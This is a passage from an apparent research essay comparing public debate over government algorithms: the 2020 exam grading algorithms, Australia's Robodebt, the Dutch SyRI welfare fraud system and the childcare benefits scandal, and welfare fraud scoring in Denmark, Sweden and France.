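| Wales | 13 August | 42% of students affected | Restored estimates, 17 August |
| Northern Ireland | 13 August | About a third of students affected | Restored estimates, 17 August |
| Ireland | 7 September | 17% of grades | Changed the model before results |

The International Baccalaureate, a school diploma taught in more than 150 countries, comes closer to a controlled test because the organisation behind it used a single model to award grades. The model combined coursework, teachers' predictions and "school context". Cyndecka's *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* describes school context as a factor based on the school's earlier record and applied to every student taking a given subject at a given level. More than 170,000 students received results in early July,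 and thousands got grades well below their teachers' predictions.

More than 24,000 people signed a petition for a reassessment, according to Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades*. Governments and regulators were much quieter. On 8 August Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the organisation to redo its grades. Writing after the British reversals, Cyndecka knew of complaints under the same privacy law in other European countries, but of no other authority that had demanded information. As with World, one regulator had acted ahead of others that applied the same rules.

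*How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* (O'Hare and Amparbeng) suggests that the students found it hard to protest because they were scattered around the world and no single politician was responsible for their grades. Many complained on Twitter instead. A count of debates by country could therefore show silence almost everywhere, even though thousands of people were involved in an international argument.

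On 17 August the organisation adjusted its results and promised that nobody's grade would fall. England, Wales and Northern Ireland backed down the same day, and the Norwegian draft was nine days old, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

### How a scandal in one country affects the next

The four British reversals count as closer to two confirmations that this kind of algorithm provokes revolt. Welsh ministers kept defending their system, which could draw on the AS-level exams students had taken the year before. They changed course mainly because the other governments had, and because Welsh applicants might otherwise be at a disadvantage. Northern Ireland's education minister, Peter Weir, told the assembly that his government could not go its own way because England had about 85% of the UK's students.

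Ireland had more time to learn from its neighbours. In May it had announced "calculated grades" for the Leaving Certificate, its final school exam. The planned model combined teachers' estimates with the class's results in an earlier exam, the school's record from 2017 to 2019 and national results in each subject. An external reviewer from the Scottish Qualifications Authority helped oversee the process, according to the OECD's *Implementation of Ireland's Leaving Certificate 2020-21* (2023).

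After the Scottish and English systems were reversed, an opinion piece in The Irish Times, *Ireland sleep walking into a calculated Leaving Certificate grades disaster*, warned that the Irish system had the same basic components as those two. On 1 September, six days before results, the government removed schools' past performance from the model. The Journal's *Leaving Cert 2020* (2020) reports that the education minister, Norma Foley, said she had taken experience elsewhere into account.

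The change led different people to object. Freddie Sherry, a student whose points total had fallen from his teachers' estimate of 542 to 487, sued because the government had removed his school's record from the model, whereas British students had protested against the use of such records. More than 60 other challenges depended on his case, which he lost.

The judge, Charles Meenan, accepted that the government had given up some statistical accuracy to keep public acceptance, according to RTÉ's *High Court dismisses Leaving Cert calculated grades challenge*. He also said that the UK system was very different from Ireland's and in some ways less sophisticated. People had compared the two anyway, so a scandal abroad can threaten a system that only resembles the one that caused it.

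It is not certain how much the British row changed. According to The Irish Times' *High Court judge dismisses lead challenge over Leaving Cert calculated grades process*, Foley had serious misgivings about using school records well before the row began, and officials tried up to 60 versions of the model. She might have removed the records anyway, but the court's account makes it fairly clear that the controversy abroad was one reason she acted when she did.

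A researcher who ignores this influence could misread the difference between England and Ireland. England abandoned its algorithm after results day, while Ireland kept a form of standardisation. The OECD notes that the Irish public has historically trusted the Leaving Certificate, but that trust may not explain the calmer response, because Irish students never received the grades that the original model would have given them. The Irish government later found two errors in the process and raised grades for 6,100 students, but it kept the system.

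The influence can also pass through the law. *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (Information Rights and Wrongs blog, 2020) points out that the Baccalaureate's organisers could hardly redo only the Norwegian grades, since they had processed everyone's data in the same way. A final order from one fairly small country might therefore have changed results worldwide. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had also seen the Baccalaureate's model before the organisers used it.

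*COVID-19 and the second exams fiasco across the UK* (Kippin and Cairney, 2022) describes how all four UK governments cancelled exams again in 2021 but used teachers' assessments without a standardising algorithm. Ireland again left out schools' past results. Anyone who began the comparison in 2021 would have found calmer countries and different systems, both partly because of what happened in 2020.

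Comparative researchers call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who asked whether societies with the same custom had developed it separately or copied it. Adding more countries does not help if they all reacted to the same scandal. It is better to order the reactions by date, treat closely linked reversals as one case, and search court files and ministers' statements for references to events abroad. Among the World cases, Kenya's suspension is especially useful because no other country had yet suspended the project. Indonesia's ministry acted almost two years later and could already look at what Kenya and Spain had done.

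## Checking the news media: Australia's Robodebt

News coverage is better documented than most of the other possible causes, and for Robodebt there is also good evidence of how the government reacted to it. The royal commission obtained ministers' private messages and questioned the media adviser who had tried to contain the story. In most countries, researchers can only guess how ministers reacted to critical articles.

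### How the scheme produced false debts

Australian law bases income support on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

A casual worker might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the financial year, or A$1,000 a fortnight, then lose her job and spend the second half on benefits, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer has reported A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and gets A$500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

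The size of the false debt depends on the benefit. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of A$500 a fortnight would cut her benefit by A$200, so the system would bill her A$2,600 for the 13 fortnights, even though she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$2,860.

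Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. The Conversation cites official figures showing that around 53% of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. It also quotes a former student who worked full-time for six months before claiming a study allowance, and whose wages the system spread over the whole year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, told ANU Reporter that when he warned about the error in 2017, he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

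The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had reason to expect mistakes. In 2014 it compared debts based on averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### How the burden of proof moved

The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the royal commission's overview, describes the older method. Officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases, checked the file, contacted the claimant and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

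Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Disproving it could require payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Anyone who did not respond got a debt based on averaging. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. People who logged on and confirmed the annual figure could also get such a debt, because nobody had warned them that the system would then spread that figure across the year. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

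### From cabinet approval to corruption findings

A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had already advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

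Staff ran the scheme by hand from 2015. A small online release followed in July 2016, and in September the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. By December, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that month explaining how averaging produced errors.

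The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. His report in April criticised the system's technical problems but accepted that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available. Social Services had given him its 2014 legal advice only when he pressed for it, with an explanation that the royal commission later found to be untrue. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report against anyone who questioned the scheme's legality, including a Senate committee.

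Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled a number of debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it.

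Two Federal Court cases changed the government's position in 2019. In the first, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

By September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had also concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that such data were not enough. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

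A class action began the same day. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and it settled the class action on the day the trial was due to start.

The royal commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debts. It put the cost of running and winding back the scheme at about A$971 million and the savings at about A$406 million, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese noted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear route for challenging automated decisions and a body to audit them.

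The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which published its findings on 11 March 2026 (NACC (2026)). It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official to prosecutors because it had too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

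It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. Morrison had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister. The royal commission had found that he allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026) argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new report clears him of that too.

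Compensation was still being processed in 2026. The government had agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, according to Women's Agenda's *Commonwealth government reaches $475 million settlement with Robodebt victims*. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due compensation.

### Which outlets broke the story

Claimants complained to one another online before most journalists took an interest. Coatney (2025), in *Beyond the fast and the furious*, traces the early reporting to two newsrooms. Hack, a youth programme on the public broadcaster ABC, interviewed students and drew on a popular Reddit thread. Christopher Knaus, a reporter at the digital news outlet Guardian Australia, spoke to a whistleblower during the quiet summer news season.

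Other newsrooms were slower. Darren O'Donovan, a legal academic who wrote about the scheme, recalled that editors had treated it as a "welfare" or "summer" story. The table, based on Coatney's account, shows how five outlets covered Robodebt at first and later.

| Outlet | Type | Early coverage | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Public broadcaster | Students' complaints, 2016 | Award-winning report on debt notices sent to a dead pensioner |
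| Guardian Australia | Digital news outlet | Whistleblower's account, 2016 | Award-winning reports on leaks about the scheme |
| The Sydney Morning Herald | Commercial newspaper | Critical article, January 2017 | A recipient's own story, then personal details about her, 2017 |
| The Australian | Commercial newspaper | Stories supplied by the minister's office, 2016 and January 2017 | Columnist called the scheme "an utter disgrace", 2020 |
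| A Current Affair | Commercial television | Minister's warning that debtors might go to prison, 2016 | Programmes sympathetic to recipients, 2017 and 2018 |

A Current Affair, in the last row, had given the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, one of his largest audiences. Its reporter later noted that fraud had made up only 0.1% of Robodebt cases at the time of Tudge's warning. Yet the programme was soon asking whether the scheme was a sham. An outlet's owner and usual audience therefore did not reliably predict how it would cover Robodebt.

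### The minister's media strategy

Tudge's media adviser, Rachelle Miller, first saw the scheme as a good story for a government that wanted to look tough on welfare. Crikey (2023) reports her evidence that she gave exclusive "drops" to favoured journalists because a drop was more likely than a general press release to produce a positive front page. Other outlets would then tend to follow the same line.

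In January 2017 Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister, sent Tudge an urgent message about a critical article in The Sydney Morning Herald while Tudge was on holiday abroad. Later that month Turnbull wrote that it was important to settle the matter before parliament returned. Miller testified that Tudge told her to "shut this story down", according to SBS News' *'Shut this story down'*.

According to Crikey, Miller responded by placing stories about people with large welfare debts in what she called friendly, right-wing outlets. One appeared in The Australian on 26 January. When a radio presenter suggested that Tudge must be happy with it, Tudge called it "a very significant story" and did not mention that his office had supplied it. Holmes later told him he should have said so.

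She also said that critical coverage had not worried the office much at first because readers of the ABC, The Guardian and similar outlets mostly voted for Labor or the Greens, "so we were not losing any votes". Coatney quotes her as saying in the same statement that the office was still concerned that the attention continued. According to Miller, the prime minister's office had reported that the scheme was popular in key marginal seats. The Canberra Times reports that some in the government even thought the media interest was helping in those seats.

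Tudge asked for the welfare file of every person who appeared in the media. After receiving legal advice that this was allowed, his office gave journalists selected details that contradicted what those people had said. In the best-known case, Andie Fox, a single mother, wrote in The Sydney Morning Herald in February 2017 that Centrelink, the agency that paid benefits, had "terrorised" her. Details of her finances soon appeared in the press. She complained to the police and to the Information Commissioner, who ruled in 2018 that her privacy had not been breached.

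The royal commission was harsher, finding that Tudge had abused his power by using recipients' information to discourage criticism. Holmes also found that the intimidation had shut down most victims' stories in the media. The result was suppressed silence within an otherwise loud national debate. A count of news stories after February 2017 would probably miss many people who still objected but stayed quiet after seeing what happened to Fox.

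Much of this account rests on what Miller remembered about six years later. Turnbull's messages from the time support her description of the pressure, and Tudge admitted that advisers had recommended the early publicity as a good story. Her account of the scheme's popularity is weaker because it reports second-hand what the prime minister's office believed.

### Two studies of the coverage

Coatney collected 500 articles and videos published between the scheme's introduction in 2015 and September 2024. She searched a news database for items about Robodebt and journalism, then added related broadcasts and online reports. She read them closely for what journalists wrote or said about their own work. She concludes that reporters increasingly resisted the government's version, spent more time on what claimants told them and criticised their profession's earlier coverage.

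One example is Jenna Price, a columnist who apologised in 2023 for colleagues who had accepted the idea that people on benefits were cheats. But the search was more likely to find journalists who discussed their own coverage, so it could easily have missed those who never reconsidered it. Coatney also does not count the stories that supported or criticised the scheme each year. Her study is better evidence of how some journalists changed their minds than of what the average Australian read.

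Researchers at the University of New South Wales compared 42 news articles from 2016 and 2023. In the 2016 articles, journalists mostly presented the people who received debts as cheats and frauds, according to Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*. By 2023, journalists were calling these people vulnerable victims and were much more likely to quote them. The researchers think this suggests it is important for advocates to get such people into the news.

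The change is striking, but the study leaves out the six years in between. By 2023 a court had declared the method inadequate, the government had paid refunds and a royal commission was questioning ministers, so describing recipients as victims took little courage. The court cases and the inquiry may have changed the coverage, and the comparison cannot show whether sympathetic reporting helped bring them about.

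The mass notices began only in September 2016 and the outcry in December, so hostile articles from earlier that year would mostly show how journalists wrote about welfare before they had met Robodebt's victims. A sample with articles from each month between December 2016 and November 2019 would be far more useful for this question.

### What the coverage changed

The press did have some effect. According to the NACC, Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to deal with its problems and resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. The Attorney-General's Department describes a narrower suspension, from February to August 2017, in which Human Services stopped applying averaged tax data to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished the review.

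Tudge also required staff to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The royal commission accepted that he partly wanted to make the scheme work better, but found that he also wanted to repair its image and avoid scrutiny of its basic features. Claimants still had to disprove the debt, and the department still used averaging. The scheme ran for almost three years after the worst of the publicity.

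One reason was that critics lacked an authoritative ruling. When a journalist showed that a particular debt was wrong, the department could correct it and insist that the system was sound. After April 2017 it could also point to the Ombudsman. The tribunal's decisions would have been a strong reply, but the tribunal had not published them, so reporters could not easily quote them.

From July 2015 the department used averaging on a much larger scale than before, with staff doing the work by hand, but public criticism gathered momentum only in December 2016. Media structure cannot explain why criticism grew then, because Australia's newspapers, media owners and public broadcaster had hardly changed since July 2015.

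The department went from reviewing about 20,000 cases a year under the old method to sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly fifty times as many. In each notice, the government questioned a person's past income, and many notices led to a demand for thousands of dollars. Because so many people were affected at once, journalists in a country with quite different news media might well have found the story too.

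### Volunteers, the opposition and the courts

Claimants who received a wrong debt could easily think their case was an isolated mistake. Volunteers behind #NotMyDebt, a website and social media campaign, collected people's accounts and published them together, which made the pattern visible. Journalists could then find cases without waiting for an official report. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Hearing Block 3* lists the campaign, the media, the tribunal and the Ombudsman as sources of scrutiny.

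Coatney notes that scholars now treat Robodebt as an example of what civil society, rather than journalism, can expose. That seems fair for the discovery of the problem, though the work of volunteers and journalists is hard to separate, because Hack used the Reddit thread and the volunteers needed newspapers and broadcasters to reach people who did not follow welfare campaigns online. The volunteers could not compel the department to answer, and the scheme outlasted the first wave of their campaign too.

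The Labor opposition kept raising the scheme in parliament. Albanese recalled that Morrison repeatedly replied that nothing had changed in how the department worked. In September 2019 Bill Shorten, Labor's spokesman on government services, announced the class action to the press. Labor then promised a royal commission and won the May 2022 election. Without a change of government there might have been no inquiry, and so no public record of Miller's strategy or Turnbull's messages.

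Labor also stood to gain from a scandal that damaged its opponents, and Holmes observed that more than one party had used hostile rhetoric about welfare. An opposition in another country might have agreed with the scheme or had its own record of harsh welfare policy to protect.

The courts had the decisive effect on the scheme itself. Press criticism had been intense since December 2016, but the government gave up averaging within about eight months of receiving its lawyers' advice on the Masterton case in March 2019. Unlike a journalist, a judge could require the department to justify its method. The department tried to avoid this by reducing Masterton's debt to zero, but the second case made further delay impractical.

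The coverage may have helped indirectly, by making claimants aware that they could challenge a debt or by encouraging lawyers to take their cases. Shorten credits legal aid lawyers and the class action, but he was promoting the class action himself. To measure the indirect effect, a researcher would have to ask the claimants and lawyers in the early cases where they first learned of the problem.

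### What one Australian case can support

Robodebt bears on three parts of media structure, to different degrees: ownership, party ties and public broadcasting.

Ownership of Australia's established news outlets is concentrated, and the government had friendly contacts at a major newspaper, but Australians still debated Robodebt. The case is therefore good evidence against the claim that a few powerful owners are enough to prevent a debate. It is much weaker evidence on whether they shorten or soften one, since we can't know how Australians would have reacted in early 2017 without The Australian's counter-stories.

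Miller's reasoning suggests that a news audience divided by party can make critical coverage easier for ministers to ignore, because they assume its readers would never have voted for them. If so, media structure may have less influence on whether a debate begins than on whether it achieves anything. In a country where supporters of every party rely on the same few outlets, a minister would have more reason to worry about critical coverage.

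But her evidence about marginal seats suggests a simpler explanation, that the scheme was popular with voters the government needed. If the divided audience protected the scheme, criticism in outlets that government supporters used should have endangered it. A Current Affair, which Tudge had chosen for its reach, turned against the scheme in 2017, and the government still kept it. That slightly favours the simpler explanation, although one television programme is weak evidence.

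The role of public broadcasting is the least certain. The ABC was among the first to report the problem, and the Dutch broadcaster NOS was among the first to report the tracking of unemployed people's IP addresses. But Guardian Australia was investigating Robodebt at about the same time, so the story would probably have come out without the ABC. Sweden also has public broadcasters, yet its fraud scoring went largely unnoticed for more than a decade.

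The Swedish comparison cannot settle the matter, because the two systems differed in what claimants could see. Australians received letters stating a sum of money, while Swedes did not know that software had produced a score. A better test would compare several countries whose welfare agencies sent large numbers of people wrong demands for repayment. For each country, a researcher would record how many letters went out, how long a national outlet took to publish a critical story, and how long the agency then kept the system. If countries with strong public broadcasters had shorter delays for a similar number of letters, that would be some reason to credit the broadcasters.

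## Checking advocacy groups: welfare fraud detection in four countries

Australians who received a Robodebt letter could compare it with other people's, as the #NotMyDebt volunteers did. Dutch residents had nothing similar to compare under the welfare fraud system SyRI, because the law did not require anyone to tell them that officials had analysed their data or flagged them. The Dutch still debated SyRI, largely because a group of organisations took the state to court. This makes SyRI a good test of whether advocacy capacity can turn silence into debate.

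### How SyRI flagged people

A SyRI project began when several public bodies, such as the tax authority and a municipality, wanted to look for fraud together. With the social affairs ministry, they chose a risk model, a set of indicators meant to point to fraud. They then sent their records to a foundation called the Information Bureau, as van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including employment, taxes, debts, education and health insurance.

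The bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and kept the key in a separate file. Its software compared the coded records with the risk model and listed the codes of suspicious cases. The bureau then used the key to restore the identities in only those cases and passed the cases to the ministry. Officials there looked for connections between the cases and sent risk notifications to the participating bodies. A notification marked a person as worth investigating but did not stop their benefits.

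The government published only a few examples of indicators. One was a couple living together but registered at different addresses, which matters because people who live apart can claim more. Another was a bank balance that rose sharply within a year, although an inheritance would have the same effect. The government kept the other indicators secret, even from parliament and the court, so nobody outside it could check its lawyers' claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree.

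### From silence to a lawsuit

SyRI grew out of the data exchange that Dutch public bodies agreed to in 2003. In *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, Wieringa (2023) treats the early years as two systems, Waterproof (2004–2007) and Black Box (2008–2014). Municipalities used SyRI itself from 2015 to 2019.

The data protection authority had criticised both of SyRI's predecessors. It also objected to the law that would authorise SyRI, as did the Council of State, which advises the government on bills. Both bodies thought the proposal set hardly any limits on the data officials could use, and the data protection authority wanted officials to inform the people they flagged. The government largely ignored both bodies. The two houses of parliament passed the law without debate in September and October 2013.

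Residents were silent about SyRI because they did not know about it. Two official bodies objected but got little response. Wieringa suggests that politicians saw SyRI as an administrative tool that raised no political questions. Some members of parliament later said they should have debated it.

At the end of 2016 a coalition formed to request documents from the ministry under freedom of information law. Of 113 documents, the ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, some with little left except the title. The coalition sued in March 2018. The earliest newspaper articles Wieringa cites on the case are from January 2018 and report the coming lawsuit, so the press seems to have followed the campaigners here.

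In June 2018 two members of parliament called on the government to publish the algorithm, and the state secretary refused. A year later the trade union FNV and residents of two Rotterdam districts protested against the local project. The newspaper De Volkskrant reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud. Rotterdam's mayor cancelled the project in July 2019, three months before the court hearing. By then the press, parliament, protesters and a court were all involved, and the state was defending the system, so this clearly counts as a sustained debate.

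Comparing the Netherlands in 2013 and 2019 avoids many of the problems of comparing two countries, because the law, the parliament and most of the news media were the same. But other things changed besides the arrival of the coalition. Municipalities started using SyRI in 2015, which gave critics more to object to, and two project evaluations appeared in 2018. In Capelle aan den IJssel, officials learned nothing from SyRI that they hadn't already found by other means, and pursued none of its leads. These evaluations probably added to the debate, but they came out after the coalition had sued, so they cannot explain the lawsuit.

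Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities stopped using SyRI under pressure from the case. This is plausible for Rotterdam, where people informally cited public pressure and the press. It is less convincing for Haarlem, which ended its project for lack of time. Rotterdam had also dropped an earlier project after a month in 2016 because it lacked the capacity.

### What each member of the coalition supplied

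The coalition consisted of six organisations and two writers. NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, did the legal work, and its litigation project led the case together with a civil rights group, Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten. The Platform also ran the publicity campaign, "Suspected in Advance".

In such disputes, Privacy First starts by gathering information, then lobbies quietly, then campaigns in public, and sues only if all of that fails. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) describes this method, based on an interview the group gave in 2018. The fourth group, KDVP, defends confidentiality in mental health care, so it had an obvious interest in a system that could use health insurance data.

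These four groups knew a lot about privacy and human rights but did not represent benefit claimants. The National Client Council did, because its role is to give claimants a say in policy on work and income. FNV, a large trade union, could organise people locally, as it did in Rotterdam.

The writers were the novelist Tommy Wieringa, who shares a surname with the researcher, and Maxim Februari, a philosopher and newspaper columnist. They had little personal stake in the case, but the coalition included them because they could appear on popular television talk shows. The court declared both inadmissible as claimants, which hardly mattered because their role was to attract publicity.

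Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a written submission days before the hearing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it probably influenced the result, and note that such submissions are unusual in Dutch cases. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, the court referred to Alston's submission when discussing the risk of bias.

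The coalition received €60,990 from a foundation that funds digital rights lawsuits, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *The “SyRI” welfare fraud risk-scoring algorithm*. One stated aim of the grant was to generate public debate. A lawyer for the coalition likewise said the main purpose was to start a debate and "make an impact", more than to get a verdict.

The members acted together, so it is hard to tell which contribution mattered most. The lawsuit gave journalists dates to report and gave the writers much of what they discussed. The writers were familiar guests for broadcasters, and the case might have stayed in the legal pages without them.

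According to its funder, the coalition believes that Dutch public opinion moved from indifference to wide recognition that such profiling is controversial. Surveys taken before and after the campaign would be better evidence than the campaigners' own judgement, but even those would be hard to interpret because a much larger welfare scandal was emerging at the same time.

### What the court decided

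The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. The dispute was about whether the law fairly balanced fraud prevention against privacy. The judges found that it did not, since officials could use almost any type of personal data and nobody outside could check how the risk model worked. Residents could not follow what happened to their data. The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would link fraud to low income or a migrant background, and noted that officials had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

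The ruling was narrower than the publicity might suggest. The judges examined the legislation, not the software, and did not establish that SyRI had discriminated against a particular person. They also did not decide whether a risk notification counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, or whether the state should profile claimants at all, the question the coalition most wanted to discuss. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that a similar system might survive in court if the government were more open about it.

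The government did not appeal the SyRI judgment. It gave up little, since SyRI had never found much fraud. The Digital Freedom Fund reports that the Dutch employment agency (UWV) and tax service soon promised to review their fraud systems. But UWV's IP tracking came two years after the judgment.

The ruling also made some officials more cautious. In the Walcheren region, they worried that their own fraud algorithm had the same faults as SyRI. Zajko reports that an audit found the Walcheren algorithm's risk scores were largely random.

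The campaign started a debate and ended SyRI, but the practice continued elsewhere under other names. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how journalists found ministries and agencies still pooling data to look for fraud in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The indicators included being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Members of the original coalition considered this a slightly adapted SyRI. The minister for social affairs, Carola Schouten, responded by announcing an external review.

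### The childcare benefits scandal

Many accounts treat SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the same case. Blokker describes the scandal as an application of SyRI, Zajko writes of a SyRI scandal over childcare benefits, and Johnson and colleagues write that the court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted that thousands of people would commit fraud. But OpenGlobalRights and Lighthouse Reports describe two separate systems. Their version is more convincing because the systems belonged to different bodies and did different things.

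SyRI pooled records from many bodies for projects in selected neighbourhoods, and municipalities started only five. The tax authority ran the other system, which scored applications for a single benefit by their risk of being inaccurate (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). It disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality.

The childcare system did far more damage, partly because of the rules around it. The state pays the benefit in advance and calculates the final amount at the end of the year. When the tax authority suspected fraud, it could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. Even an accurate risk score would have led to unfair demands under that rule.

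Estimates of the number of parents involved range from more than 20,000 to more than 35,000. Some debts reached six figures, and families lost their savings or fell into poverty. Members of parliament and investigative journalists pursued the matter, and a parliamentary committee published a harshly critical report. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but much of the same government then returned to office. Johnson and colleagues report that the state paid €30,000 to each family that the algorithm had falsely accused.

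The debate is easier to explain if SyRI and the childcare scandal are kept separate. SyRI was a small, unproductive system with few identifiable victims, yet the organisations sued over it. Their role is easier to see than it would be if SyRI had ruined thousands of families, because then the harm alone might explain the lawsuit. The childcare scandal did enormous harm, and much of the pressure came from parliament and the press. Blokker credits the coalition with an important part in that scandal too, but the lawsuit he cites was about SyRI.

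According to Lighthouse Reports, officials used the risk model from the childcare scandal to pick out suspicious addresses for the neighbourhood projects that continued after the SyRI judgment. The judgment came as the scandal was beginning to emerge, so a researcher cannot credit the coalition with all the Dutch interest in welfare algorithms after 2020.

### Exposure in Denmark, Sweden and France

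Denmark created a single benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, in 2012. Kayser-Bril (2020) reported in *In a quest to optimize welfare management, Denmark built a surveillance behemoth* that the authority's fraud algorithms can use the personal data of millions of people, including some who receive no benefits. Lighthouse Reports and Wired published a joint investigation in March 2023. Pulitzer Center's *How Denmark’s Welfare State Became a Surveillance Nightmare* (2023), which reprints one of the investigation's articles, describes a data mining unit that had been experimenting for eight years.

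Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice*, published in November 2024, describes how Denmark's welfare authority looks for unusual living arrangements and foreign ties. Amnesty warned of discrimination against migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes, and suggested that the system might amount to social scoring, which EU law prohibits. The Danish authorities disputed some of the findings.

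The four countries compare as follows.

| Country | Who exposed the system | Organised challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (SyRI) | The coalition, from late 2016 | Six organisations and two writers sued | Court found the legislation unlawful, 2020; similar profiling continued |
| Denmark | AlgorithmWatch, 2020; Lighthouse Reports and Wired, 2023; Amnesty, 2024 | Amnesty's investigation and recommendations | Authority still using fraud algorithms in November 2024 |
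| Sweden | Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, 2024 | Amnesty called for an end to the system | Agency withdrew the model, summer 2025 |
| France | La Quadrature du Net and others | 25 organisations went to court for a ban | Fund introduced a new model, January 2026 |

These examples give little support to the idea that more advocacy groups bring a quicker end to a system. France's coalition is about four times the size of the Dutch one, but France was not the first to give up its system. Its family benefits fund changed the model and continued scoring recipients. In Sweden, the agency withdrew its model within about nine months of publication, although no comparable coalition had sued. The French case was still before the court in 2026, so the outcome there may still change.

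The quality of the evidence seems to explain more. In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports had data on people the algorithm had selected, so it could test whether the algorithm treated groups differently. In Denmark, Amnesty could examine only four of about 60 algorithms, and the data were redacted, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). This made it harder for Amnesty to show what the system had done to claimants, and an agency can dispute a risk more easily than a measured difference in treatment.

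Amnesty has far more members and money than a specialist newsroom, but the newsroom had better data, so an organisation's size is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence.

Who received the evidence also mattered. Sweden's data protection authority began an inquiry after the publication, and the Dutch coalition went to a court that had to rule on its case. An agency that faces only a critical report can reply to it and continue as before.

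The agencies also differed in how much they relied on their systems. Officials could abandon SyRI without losing much, but the French fund would need another way to choose cases for its inspectors if it dropped its own system. Even long use does not make a system permanent, since Sweden's agency withdrew its fraud scores after using them for more than a decade.

Denmark is the hardest of the four to classify. By the end of 2024, a German organisation, an international newsroom and an international human rights group had all described its system. These publications show that the system was publicly known, but not that Danes were arguing about it. To find out whether they were, a researcher would have to search Danish newspapers and parliamentary records for a sustained debate. If there was none, the researcher would still have to find out whether Danes accepted the checks or had objected without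 being heard.

### What a challenge costs

Budgets are the most obvious measure of advocacy capacity. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Annual Report 2023*, the fund had spent more than €4 million since 2018 on nearly 70 organisations and individuals in around 30 countries, and had just approved its hundredth grant. That averages roughly €40,000 per grant and about three grants per country over five years. The SyRI grant was about 50% larger than average, but still tiny compared with the cost of running a national welfare system.

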